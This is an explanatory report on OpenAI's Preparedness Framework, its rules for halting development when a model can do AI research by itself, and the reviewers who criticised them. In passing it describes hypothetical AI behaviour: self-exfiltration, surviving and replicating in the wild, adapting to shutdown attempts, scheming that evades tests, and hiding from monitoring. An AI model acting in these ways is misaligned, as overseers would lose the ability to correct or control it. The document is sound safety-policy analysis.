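# OpenAI's commitment to halt development at AI self-improvement: the Preparedness Framework and its leaders' statements, 2023–2026

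## OpenAI's first commitments to slow down or stop, 2023

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, has had a written policy since December 2023 for measuring dangerous capabilities in its models, including the ability to do AI research, and deciding what safeguards they require. The second version of this policy, the Preparedness Framework, dates from April 2025. In it, OpenAI commits to halt further development if a model can do AI research by itself and the company has not yet specified adequate safeguards. Over the same years, OpenAI's leaders have made building an automated AI researcher a central goal, and reaching it could trigger that commitment.

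### Recursive self-improvement

AI research is largely a cycle. Researchers think of a change to the way a model learns, write the code, train a small model to see whether the change helps, and test the successful changes at a larger scale. A model that can do some of these steps speeds up the cycle, which produces a better model that can do more of them. This loop is called recursive self-improvement (RSI).

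The loop won't necessarily run away, because good ideas may get harder to find and experiments need computer chips, which take time to make. But if the first improvement took a year and each later one took half as long as the one before, any number of improvements would take less than two years in total. That is absurd as a forecast, since something would run out first, but it shows why people care whether each improvement speeds up the next. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the first version of the policy, calls the runaway case an "intelligence explosion" and warns that a burst of gains could outstrip people's ability to anticipate and react to them.

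The main reason to choose a stopping point in advance is that tighter security takes time to put in place, and a company that starts only once it has the dangerous model has started too late. A second reason is commercial pressure. A model that does AI research unaided would be about the most valuable thing an AI company could own, and rivals would probably be close behind, so the people deciding whether to stop would have a strong incentive not to. A public rule that predates the model is harder to argue away. Zach Stein-Perlman (2023), in *OpenAI preparedness framework*, praised the policy on roughly these grounds when it came out, because OpenAI had specified publicly and in advance how further development would depend on test results.

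### The Charter and the essays of 2023

OpenAI had already promised in its 2018 Charter, a short statement of principles, to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI made the promise because it worried that the last stage of building AGI might become a race with no time for safety precautions. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The Charter names no outside judge of the odds or of the other project's values, so presumably OpenAI would decide both.

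The company's newer statement of principles does not include the promise. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), set out five: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, pointed out that none of them involves stepping aside for another project. The nearest thing is Altman's prediction that there will be periods when the company needs to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI developers to solve serious problems "before proceeding further with our work". OpenAI does not seem to have withdrawn the old promise, however. The Charter was on its website in June 2026, clause included, in the same month that OpenAI (2026) described its work, in a public policy agenda, as guided by the five new principles. It is hard to say what force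 the clause has.

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, OpenAI argued that an AGI good enough to accelerate its own progress could bring major changes surprisingly quickly, and that even a transition that started slowly would probably go fast in its final stages. It thought a slower takeoff, meaning a slower passage from the first AGI to systems far beyond it, would be easier to make safe, so coordination among AGI developers to slow down "at critical junctures" would likely be important. OpenAI thought slowing down might be important even if alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) needed no extra time, because society might need time to adapt.

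In the essay, OpenAI said it was important that developers like itself submit to independent audits before releasing new systems. Later, it wrote, developers might also need independent review before starting to train a system, and the most advanced developers might need to agree to limit how fast the computing power used to create new models grows. It also wanted public standards for when a developer should stop a training run.

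In May, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever also suggested, in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), that the leading developers could agree to limit how fast frontier AI capability grows each year. A new organisation similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency would back the agreement, with power to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Companies could begin implementing parts of this voluntarily. The founders did not specify the yearly rate or a unit for measuring it.

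The choice of limit matters a lot for self-improvement. Compute is fairly easy to count, since large numbers of chips use a great deal of electricity. But a model that discovers better training methods gets more capability out of the same chips, so a developer could stay within a compute limit while its models improved rapidly. A limit on capability would cover this case, but there is no agreed scale for measuring whether AI capability grew by, say, 30% in a year.

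Nearly all the proposals to slow down in these two essays are for the field to act together, an idea OpenAI returned to in 2026. The company wrote that it was itself becoming more cautious as its systems got closer to AGI, that it would operate as if the risks were existential, and that it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and harms shifted. It gave no test for deciding when the balance had shifted. It also did not favour stopping permanently. The founders thought that preventing superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work.

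In Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, the blogger Scott Alexander compared this attitude to an oil company's that keeps pumping while planning to get everything right at some indefinite later point. He asked whether such a company's financial interests would bias it towards waiting for final proof of a crisis, which would never come. This is a fair criticism of the February essay, which set no condition that OpenAI could be shown to have broken, though the company set one in December.

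### Version 1 of the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, labelled a beta, on December 18, 2023. Its commitments did not depend on any agreement with competitors. They concerned catastrophic risk, meaning hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or the severe harm or death of many people. The framework covered four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. A model was rated Low, Medium, High or Critical in each category, and the highest rating determined which rules applied, so a model rated Critical in cybersecurity and Low in everything else fell under the rules for Critical.

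OpenAI planned to give every model two scores in each category. For the pre-mitigation score, it would test the model at its most dangerous, without safety measures and with prompts or extra training to bring out the ability being tested. For the post-mitigation score, it would run the same tests with the safety measures on. Mitigations could include teaching the model to refuse certain requests, removing material from its training data, or limiting access to trusted users. OpenAI would run the tests before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled.

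The scores feed into these rules:

- If a model reaches High or above before mitigation, OpenAI must harden its security against theft of the model.
- OpenAI may deploy a model only if it scores Medium or below after mitigation.
- OpenAI may develop a model further only if it scores High or below after mitigation.

The commitment also applies when OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach Critical before mitigation. It must then have sufficient mitigations in place by the time the model reaches that level. In one of the framework's example scenarios, the company's Preparedness team discovers a much more effective prompting technique and projects that a new model will be Critical in cybersecurity within six months, once it finishes training. OpenAI then stops training that model until it has mitigations that will keep the score at High. Work that makes a model safer may continue throughout,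 but work that makes it more capable may continue only if OpenAI can "reasonably assure" itself that this is safe.

The decision belongs to the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. The Preparedness team runs the tests and writes a monthly report. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal body whose members the leadership appoints, reviews the evidence and recommends what to do, treating a pause in development as a last resort. The leadership can also decide without the SAG, and the board of directors can reverse the decision. Changes to the framework itself follow the same path, so the people the rule binds can also rewrite it unless the board objects. The development rule lasted about sixteen months. OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) still included it in February 2025, two months before version 2 replaced it.

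### Model autonomy

The Preparedness Framework put self-improvement in its model autonomy category, along with a model's ability to escape and operate on its own. A model rated Medium was one that could chain actions together to acquire resources, for instance by renting a server or completing a job on the freelance site Fiverr, or one that could do well-specified coding tasks on a toy project.

At High, a model can "execute open-ended, novel ML [machine learning] tasks on a production ML codebase", and these tasks would be a significant step toward self-improvement. OpenAI's example was a pull request (a proposed code change) that trains a new model on highly diverse data to make it better at editing code. A model with this ability would immediately speed up AI research. In OpenAI's view, it would not yet have shown that it could sustain the improvements, and it would still need compute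 that it did not control.

Critical has alternative definitions, and a model need meet only one of them:

- It can "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" with minimal human instruction, which means that nobody lists the approaches for it.
- It can self-exfiltrate, or copy itself out of OpenAI's systems, under the security in force at the time.
- It can conduct AI research fully autonomously. The example is to "autonomously identify and validate a 2x compute efficiency improvement".

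OpenAI reasoned that a model that could copy itself and survive would be very hard to control and might adapt to people's attempts to shut it down. It also reasoned that a model able to do AI research by itself could set off an intelligence explosion.

### What would have to stop: an example

OpenAI might leave a model running on its own computers, with instructions only to reduce the compute that training needs. The model might then think of a change to the training method, write the code, test it on small models and then on larger ones, and show that the same performance now takes half the compute. This is almost word for word OpenAI's example of Critical, so the pre-mitigation score would be Critical. If a researcher had picked the direction and checked the results, the score would more likely be High, because the definition of Critical includes the words "fully autonomously".

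OpenAI could not release this model unless mitigations lowered its score two levels, to Medium. It also could not keep making the model more capable until mitigations lowered the score to High. It would also need dependable evidence that the model would not begin Critical-level tasks unless explicitly told to.

Safety work could still continue, and so, it seems, could use of the discovery. The rule restricts the model that made the discovery, so OpenAI's researchers might apply the new training method to a different model. They would have to test that model afresh, and OpenAI also promised to focus "as a company" on the safety problem, which could be read as a broader restriction. The original model's score might also soon return to High. In a sample scorecard that OpenAI made up for illustration, a model can buy server space before mitigation but fails to do so afterwards, and its autonomy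 score drops from Medium to Low. Similarly, if OpenAI trained the efficiency-finding model to refuse unsupervised research and it then failed the test, its score would fall and development could resume, although the model would presumably still have the ability.

### Criticism at the time

SaferAI's *A brief assessment of OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework* raises a version of this last worry. It argues that if developers adjust a model only until it passes, they select for training methods that are good at gaming the tests, and possibly for models that do worse in testing than in real use. OpenAI responded in version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which called re-running the capability tests on a safeguarded model a "flawed approach" and switched to assessing how well each safeguard works.

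Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework*, was glad that the policy existed but had a more basic objection, which was that a company that stops only after training a model to Critical already has a dangerous model. Mowshowitz wanted OpenAI to stop as soon as further development might plausibly reach Critical, and did not want mitigations to count during training, because nobody knows that the training process itself is safe. The criticism seems a little harsh on timing, since the rule covers forecasts and training stops months ahead in OpenAI's own scenario. It seems right about mitigations, because OpenAI could have kept training through Critical if it judged its mitigations good enough.

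In version 2, OpenAI again required extra safeguards for models that it forecast would reach Critical, but Mowshowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, repeated the demand for a stop before that point. Mowshowitz also found the new Critical threshold for self-improvement well above the old one, though many readers had already thought the old one too high. Stein-Perlman had praised version 1 but mostly retracted the praise within a day, arguing that a system could very plausibly kill everyone without reaching Critical in any category.

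Akash (2024), in *OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, looked at the level below, High. OpenAI defined deployment as release outside the company, so a model rated High in autonomy could still be used internally to speed up research. Akash saw a substantial chance that this would lead to the kind of progress that produces an intelligence explosion, and asked OpenAI either to lower the threshold or to describe procedures for preventing such an explosion. For an author worried about RSI, this is probably the most important gap in version 1, because self-improvement doesn't require releasing the model outside the company. In version 2, OpenAI redefined High and extended its testing to significant internal agents, but it requires only security controls for self-improvement at that level.

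Both reviewers also wanted someone other than the chief executive to have a veto. Mowshowitz thought the Preparedness team, the SAG, the leadership and the board should each have one, and cited the Challenger space shuttle, whose engineers could advise against the launch but not block it. Akash asked for vetoes for the SAG's chair and the head of the Preparedness team. OpenAI granted neither request, and version 2 keeps the sentence from version 1 that denies the SAG the power to "filibuster".

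## The 2025 rule: when AI self-improvement would halt development

OpenAI replaced its first framework with Version 2 on April 15, 2025, the day before it released its o3 model. It had begun to improve models without always needing a major new training run, as it explained in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), so it needed tests it could repeat quickly. Version 2 also introduced the word "halt".

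### What version 2 changed

Version 2 reduces the capability levels from four to two, High and Critical. OpenAI dropped Low and Medium because they had played no part in its decisions. A High model could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before deploying it. A Critical model could create an unprecedented risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards during its development. OpenAI defines severe harm much as version 1 defined catastrophic risk, but now sets the human toll at thousands of people killed or gravely injured.

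OpenAI also now rates a model only on what it can do without safeguards, so a model that can do AI research keeps its rating no matter how reliably it refuses to do it.

OpenAI also split up the old model autonomy category. To become a Tracked Category, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new since about 2021, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI thought self-improvement qualified because a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities could be hard to track and perhaps impossible to undo. It moved long-range autonomy, and the ability to replicate and survive independently, to a new list of Research Categories, which have no thresholds. The ability to survive and copy itself in the wild was enough to rate a model Critical in version 1, but it no longer triggers a halt by itself. Mowshowitz thought this was clearly wrong, since a benchmark published that week suggested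 that models were close to being able to replicate.

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and now handles it through usage rules and misuse investigations. Mowshowitz objected that persuasion could be irreversible too, because the people who might stop it would be persuaded not to. Stein-Perlman agreed with the removal in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025).

### High: an assistant for every researcher

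A model counts as High in self-improvement if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra, its leading model in late 2026, at this level.

This is a lower bar than being able to do the assistant's job, as Mowshowitz noted, because many small kinds of help can add up to the same benefit. Mowshowitz also asked why the baseline is 2024, since the models of April 2025 would already have been very close to High against a 2021 baseline. A fixed baseline is useful whichever year it is, because if OpenAI compared each model with the year before, a steady speedup could continue for years without ever looking large.

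At the High level, OpenAI must limit access to people who need it, require multi-factor authentication, have more than one person approve changes to critical infrastructure, keep security staff on call around the clock and bring in outside auditors. Stein-Perlman found these security controls too general to show how secure OpenAI would be.

Controls like these make a model harder to steal, but they barely limit what OpenAI does with it. A model rated High in cybersecurity needs safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI uses it internally at scale. A High rating in self-improvement carries no such requirement of its own, though Stein-Perlman tentatively wished it did. This gap seems odd, because a model that writes much of OpenAI's research code has many chances to do damage without leaving the company's systems. OpenAI treats High mainly as a warning, the point by which it must have made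 significant progress on the safety research, operations and security required at Critical.

### Critical: two indicators

OpenAI describes a Critical model as one capable of recursive self-improvement, or "fully automated AI R&D". It then defines this by two indicators, either of which is enough:

- The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent".
- The lagging indicator is a model that causes a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the calendar time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and does so sustainably for several months.

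As in version 1, the worry is that gains would come faster than people could oversee them.

The indicators don't quite match the description. Suppose an agent could do every part of AI research about as well as an ordinary good researcher, and OpenAI ran ten thousand copies of it. That would be fully automated research by any normal meaning, and under version 1 the model would have been Critical at once. But no single copy is superhuman, so unless OpenAI counted the copies together, the model would become Critical only after several months of fivefold progress. The lagging indicator can also apply without full automation, if people still choose the research directions and the model speeds up everything else enough.

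### The arithmetic

OpenAI's example of the faster pace is a generation every four weeks, which implies that the original step from o1 to o3 took about 20 weeks. The publicly known length of that step depends on which version of o1 and which o3 date one uses. OpenAI released o1-preview on September 12, 2024, and the full o1 on December 5. It announced o3 on December 20 and released it on April 16, 2025.

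| Interval | Length | One fifth |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview to o3's announcement | 14 weeks | about 3 weeks |
| Full o1 to o3's release | 19 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| o1-preview to o3's release | 31 weeks | about 6 weeks |

The middle row fits OpenAI's figure, although most of that interval fell in 2025.

The model then has to keep this up for "several months". If that means three to six months, OpenAI will have made 15 to 30 months of progress at the 2024 pace before the indicator is met. At four weeks a generation, three to six months is enough time for roughly three to six new generations of model. Mowshowitz also got three, but thought at least four more likely because each new model could speed up work on the next. On this view, the lagging indicator would be met far too late to be useful.

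The calculations also assume that the pace jumps directly to five times the 2024 rate. If OpenAI first spent six months at three times that rate, it would make progress that would have taken 18 months in 2024, and none of it would count towards the threshold. OpenAI's rival Anthropic used a twofold speedup for its comparable threshold.

### Specified, or in place?

When a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". Taken alone, this wording would let OpenAI resume as soon as it had written the safeguards down.

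The rest of the framework is stricter. It requires a Critical model to have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. Safeguards that have been specified but not implemented can't do this. So the best reading is that specifying the safeguards ends the halt, but any development after that requires working safeguards.

OpenAI seems to have understood the matching cybersecurity rule similarly. When it could not rule out that a model was Critical in that category, it paused the internal activities that did not meet its stricter controls, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI restarted a large training run after new safety and security requirements "were put in place". The restart supports the stricter reading of when work can resume,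 and the partial pause suggests that "halt" can mean stopping some activities while others continue.

As with version 1's rule, the halt is most naturally read as applying only to the model that reached Critical. Halting that model's development would do little to slow research if the model were being used to design a successor.

### Who decides

The process starts with automated tests. For each test, OpenAI sets in advance a score that indicates a model may have crossed a threshold. It compiles the results in a Capabilities Report. The SAG, the internal review group, weighs these results along with the reliability of the tests and any other evidence. It can then conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, conclude that it hasn't, or ask for a deeper investigation, for example by outside experts.

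A Safeguards Report describes how the model could cause severe harm, what would prevent it, how well those measures work and how much risk remains. The SAG judges whether the safeguards are enough and makes a recommendation, which it tries to keep as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The chief executive makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk, but the board can reverse that decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and ask for information.

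These procedures suit a product launch better than a halt in development. The automated tests are due before deployment, and OpenAI commits to testing during development only where its forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release. The framework also covers significant internal agents, but these have no public launch date to serve as a deadline for assessing them.

### If a rival goes first

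Version 2 added a clause about competitors. Fortune (2025) reported it as a policy under which OpenAI might release a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. That is roughly what the clause allows, but there are conditions. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that another developer has developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It may then adjust the safeguards it requires of itself in that area, but only if it:

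- judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- publicly acknowledges the adjustment, and
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to show this.

OpenAI reasons that its own safeguards can do less good once a comparable system is available without them. This makes sense for some kinds of misuse. If anyone can already get detailed help with a cyberattack from one company's model, a second company's refusal to help may not prevent many attacks.

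It makes much less sense for self-improvement. A second company with a model improving itself under weak safeguards adds to the risk of losing control, so the first condition should be hard to meet. OpenAI might answer that it is safer for a careful developer to keep up with a reckless one, and OpenAI would make that assessment itself. The clause doesn't mention the halt, but the halt ends when OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, so a lower standard could end it sooner.

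The two reviewers were fairly positive about this clause. Mowshowitz liked the public admission, but he also wanted OpenAI to name the other company and a trusted third party to compare their safeguards. Otherwise, two companies could each call the other reckless. Stein-Perlman didn't trust OpenAI to stay more protective, but thought a promise to publish evidence was better than none and that the clause might make it easier for OpenAI to admit its safeguards were inadequate.

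### Criticism of the threshold

The case for the current threshold depends on OpenAI foreseeing that a model will reach Critical and acting before its rule strictly requires it to. Despite the complaint about timing, the lagging indicator can serve as a backstop, because the leading indicator should apply first. OpenAI must also add safeguards to models it only forecasts will reach Critical, and it promises to start work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold. But the leading indicator, a superhuman research agent, is already very late, and the instruction to halt is attached to the threshold, so a forecast alone does not clearly trigger it. Stein-Perlman thought version 1 was better on forecasting.

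It would be hard to tell when the threshold had been reached. OpenAI gives no test for a "superhuman" research scientist, no measure of a generation, and no length for "several months". OpenAI would also have to show that the model caused the speedup, and not the far larger number of computer chips it has now than in 2024. Even the ordinary pace of progress is hard to measure. For the efficiency of the first stage of training, one of the better-studied trends, the research group Epoch AI estimates a doubling time of anywhere from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

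A twofold speedup might be lost in uncertainty that large, while a fivefold one would probably be visible, which is perhaps the best argument for the high threshold. There is also no accepted metric that OpenAI could have used instead. In June 2026, commenting on OpenAI's proposals for federal regulation, the Institute for Security and Technology listed metrics for recursive self-improvement among the things that do not yet exist. OpenAI could also interpret the vague terms cautiously. It says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, and it took new precautions in cybersecurity on that basis. Version 2 doesn't require it to do the same for self-improvement.

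A lot therefore depends on who applies the terms, and OpenAI applies them itself. In version 1, OpenAI promised that qualified third parties would audit the results. Version 2 provides for outside testing only where OpenAI thinks a deployment warrants it. Stein-Perlman wrote that OpenAI ignored the earlier promise, and called version 2 "weaker but more honest". The system card for GPT-5.5, released in 2026, listed outside evaluators for biology and cybersecurity but none for self-improvement. Both reviewers expected OpenAI's leadership to get its way despite the internal checks.

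OpenAI has since announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), that four outside research organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as apparently much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Altman had promised. Independent evidence on these subjects would be useful in any decision about Critical, but OpenAI would still make that decision.

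Version 2 gives examples of safeguards for High but none for Critical. At High, OpenAI can argue that misalignment won't cause severe harm on any of several grounds: the model can't act autonomously, it has good values, it follows instructions, people and other AI systems are monitoring it, or it lacks the access to do damage. OpenAI could hardly make the first argument about a superhuman research agent. Stein-Perlman was very concerned about the next two, because OpenAI would rely largely on testing the model's behaviour, and a scheming model could misbehave so rarely that it never did so during a test. The remaining two, monitoring and restricted access, would have to work against a system that is better at research than the people who designed those safeguards. Mowshowitz knew of no safeguards that would plausibly be adequate at Critical, and asked OpenAI to say so if it agreed.

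In a way, the halt clause makes up for the lack of a written standard, because the default is to stop development until one exists. In 2025 it would have been hard to list the right protections for a system nobody had seen. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it does not appear to have done so. In August 2026, when a model was already close to the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the update as forthcoming. OpenAI declared the model Critical two weeks later.

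OpenAI has since published more of the standard. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, proposes structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes protections from research through to release. These are improvements, but OpenAI was writing them when it already had a valuable model, which is the situation a rule made in advance is supposed to avoid.

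### A limit based on time horizons

A May 2026 proposal would replace OpenAI's definition with a numerical threshold. OpenAI would halt development when a model's time horizon passed two months, and an independent body would decide whether that had happened.

The time horizon is METR's measure of how long a task a model can do by itself. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to the model. It then fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the human time rises, and the horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-month horizon would succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two months. The proposal's figure is two months because a good researcher needs about that long to write a paper that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, would accept. Its forecast was that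 models would reach that horizon in roughly two years, with horizons doubling about every three and a half months.

The proposed two-month limit would probably stop OpenAI much earlier than the current rule, and outsiders could check the result. But two months could mean about 340 hours of full-time work or about 1,460 calendar hours, and at that doubling rate models would reach the two thresholds around seven months apart. Measuring a horizon this long would also be expensive, because people would have to spend months on each comparison task. And because the horizon shows what a model can finish alone, it could miss a model that speeds up research enormously by doing a great many short tasks. The proposal describes two months as somewhat arbitrary, but it still seems better than "superhuman", a standard nobody can check.

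### Legal force

The Preparedness Framework is a voluntary policy. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for its legal duties. It serves as the safety framework that California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires, and as a public summary of the one OpenAI maintains under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The California act requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish or face civil penalties.

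The later document keeps much of the biological and cybersecurity material, and the top tier in each of those areas repeats the old Critical definition almost word for word. Self-improvement now comes under "loss of control", and both of its 2025 definitions, with their research assistant and fivefold speedup, are gone. A model is in the top tier of that category if it outperforms the most expert humans on most complex projects, works autonomously for extended periods, and can hide well enough that monitoring cannot reliably rule out its evading human control.

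The document also no longer includes the halt clause. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, OpenAI commits not to deploy the model until further measures reduce that risk. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI "may" approve continued development and internal use. One can infer that a model with unacceptable risk should not get this approval, but nothing instructs OpenAI to halt. The document also applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released, although a self-improving model could do most of its work before release. It covers internal models only in some cases, where the risk is that a model gets around oversight.

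When OpenAI announced the new legal document, it described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach, including for practices that go beyond the law (OpenAI, 2026). The halt appears to be one of those practices. California's act also prohibits materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, which might give the older framework some indirect force if OpenAI falsely claimed to follow it. But OpenAI can change that framework more quietly than the legal document, for which it must publish material changes and its reasons within 30 days. The Preparedness Framework sets no such deadline.

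## OpenAI's plan to automate its own research, and its reported progress

In June 2025, two months after OpenAI adopted the halt clause, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay on his personal blog, that a weak form of recursive self-improvement had already begun. He thought that perhaps the most significant thing about advanced AI was that people could use it to speed up AI research. Progress would obviously be very different, he wrote, if researchers could do ten years of work in one year, or in one month. He acknowledged that this differed from an AI system rewriting its own code with nobody involved. Existing tools would help people build better ones, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement".

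Altman also described physical loops in which income from AI pays for more data centres, and robots might eventually build more robots, chip factories and data centres. These loops could ease the shortage of chips that might otherwise slow self-improvement.

He then suggested that developers should first solve the alignment problem, so that they can robustly guarantee that AI systems act on what people collectively want over the long term. After that, they should make superintelligence cheap and widely available, without letting any person, company or country control too much of it. Altman didn't mention stopping, slowing down or the Preparedness Framework. At most, his order makes alignment a condition for wide access. A company could follow this order and still build superintelligence for its own use before solving alignment, which is roughly the situation the halt clause is meant for.

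### The goals for 2026 and 2028

In a livestream on October 28, 2025, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said OpenAI wanted an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Pachocki described the 2028 system as able to deliver larger research projects autonomously. Altman cautioned that these were internal goals and that OpenAI might completely fail to meet them, but he thought the public should know about them because the effects could be so large. Pachocki said superintelligence was possibly less than a decade away.

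Publishing the dates was useful because outsiders can now ask whether OpenAI is on schedule, but they can't easily check the answer. OpenAI defines an intern as a system that people direct and that can complete clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't cover how often the system succeeds or how much direction it needs, though both matter a great deal.

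### What OpenAI reported in September 2026

OpenAI announced on September 6, 2026, that by its own measurements it had reached the intern goal, and that it was making strong progress towards the 2028 goal. Most of the evidence in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is about how much its researchers use coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code over many steps.

At the start of the year, the median researcher used agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day at the prices OpenAI charges its customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000 worth. Over 250 working days, that would come to about $150,000 for the median researcher and $1.75 million for the one at the 90th percentile, though OpenAI presumably pays less than its customers do. OpenAI counts anyone in its research organisation as a researcher,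 including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

OpenAI also compared the total time agents ran with the total time people worked. The agents' total was lower until June, but by mid-August the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. Use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, increased as the number rose, but OpenAI's computing power also grew a lot over the same period, so agents may explain only part of the rise.

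OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge how well its agents did on researchers' tasks, and grouped the tasks by difficulty, measured by how long a person would probably need. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. But over the last six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention, and these tasks are much shorter than the few days in the definition of an intern. OpenAI also excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which is reasonable, but research questions often have uncertain outcomes, so the success rates probably reflect engineering more than open-ended research.

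Some of the most persuasive evidence is informal. Several teams held office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team ended its sessions and used the time to improve other systems. Posts also declined in one of the main internal help channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that picked up the traffic. The most likely explanation is that the agents were solving the researchers' problems.

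OpenAI also sorted the agents' output using Epoch AI's classification of AI research, which covers deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Output grew in every category between January and August. Code was the largest category in January, and since then help with technical problems and monitoring of training runs have grown notably. High-level planning is still a very small share. That share may understate the agents' influence, because recommending that a project be dropped takes one sentence, while building one takes thousands of lines. But OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems.

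### Why agent hours don't measure research speed

The figure of 3.1 agent-workdays means 24.8 hours of agent running time for every eight-hour human workday, often with several agents running at once, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. A researcher who leaves four agents running for a little over six hours reaches this figure whether or not any of them produces something useful, so it does not show that OpenAI's research now moves about four times as fast.

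The work that humans still have to do limits how much agents can speed up research. Suppose writing code and running experiments take up half a project, and agents make that half ten times faster. The project now takes 55% of the original time, so research is about 1.8 times as fast. Even if agents did that half instantly, research would only be twice as fast. To make the whole project five times as fast, the pace in the lagging indicator for Critical, agents would have to speed up more than 80% of the original work.

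OpenAI makes the same point without numbers. As agents take over some tasks, the hardest tasks to automate will fill more of researchers' time and become the bottleneck, and computing power may also limit progress more. OpenAI therefore expects the overall pace of research to rise more slowly than its metrics, although it thinks agents are "meaningfully accelerating" research.

This could be too pessimistic, because agents may change how people do research. A team that can test twenty ideas with little effort has less need to work out in advance which one is best. But testing twenty ideas takes more chips than testing one, so this helps only if the team has enough computing power.

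A direct measure would look at how quickly the models themselves improve. METR (2026) described two difficulties. The measure must separate AI's contribution from those of human researchers and extra computing power, and it shows an acceleration only after the better model exists. METR also warned that accounts of AI contributing to research are biased towards successes.

OpenAI has reported a good deal about what goes into its research but has given no figure for how much faster the research as a whole has become. People would need that figure to judge how close OpenAI is to the fivefold pace.

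### The self-improvement tests

OpenAI's system cards address the Preparedness Framework's thresholds more directly. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3, describes five tests of self-improvement that OpenAI introduced with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. They replaced older tests on which models had scored close to the maximum or which contained some unsolvable problems.

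| Test | What the model must do | Basis of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find and fix real bugs from OpenAI's own experiments | Share of 41 bugs solved |
| KernelGen 1P | Write fast low-level programs for OpenAI's own hardware | Correctness, and speed against a baseline |
| NanoGPT | Train a small language model faster on one H100 chip | Share of the baseline training time saved |
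| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve an open-source model within five hours on one H100 | Share of the gap closed to a version its makers trained to follow instructions |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve 72 machine-learning competition problems | Rank against a set of strong solutions |

OpenAI thought debugging might give an early sign of research ability. Bugs waste a lot of computing power, and finding them often means searching through huge amounts of information without building anything new. Experienced researchers had needed hours or days to fix the bugs in the test. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, equivalent to 32 of the 41 bugs. Its score was meaningfully better than GPT-5.6 Sol's but still below the level that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability.

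GPT-6 Astra also beat its predecessor at NanoGPT, a test that scores a model by the share of training time it saves compared with a baseline. The best human solution scores 72.38%, which makes training about 3.6 times as fast. OpenAI cautioned that success on such a small setup does not show that a model could design and run training at the scale of the company's leading models.

All five tests give the model a goal and a way to score the result. PostTrainBench Lite comes closest to research, because the model chooses its own data and training methods, but OpenAI still chooses the target. The tests seem adequate for recognising High, which is about being a useful engineering assistant. They would be much less useful for recognising Critical, because a research scientist also has to work out which questions are worth asking.

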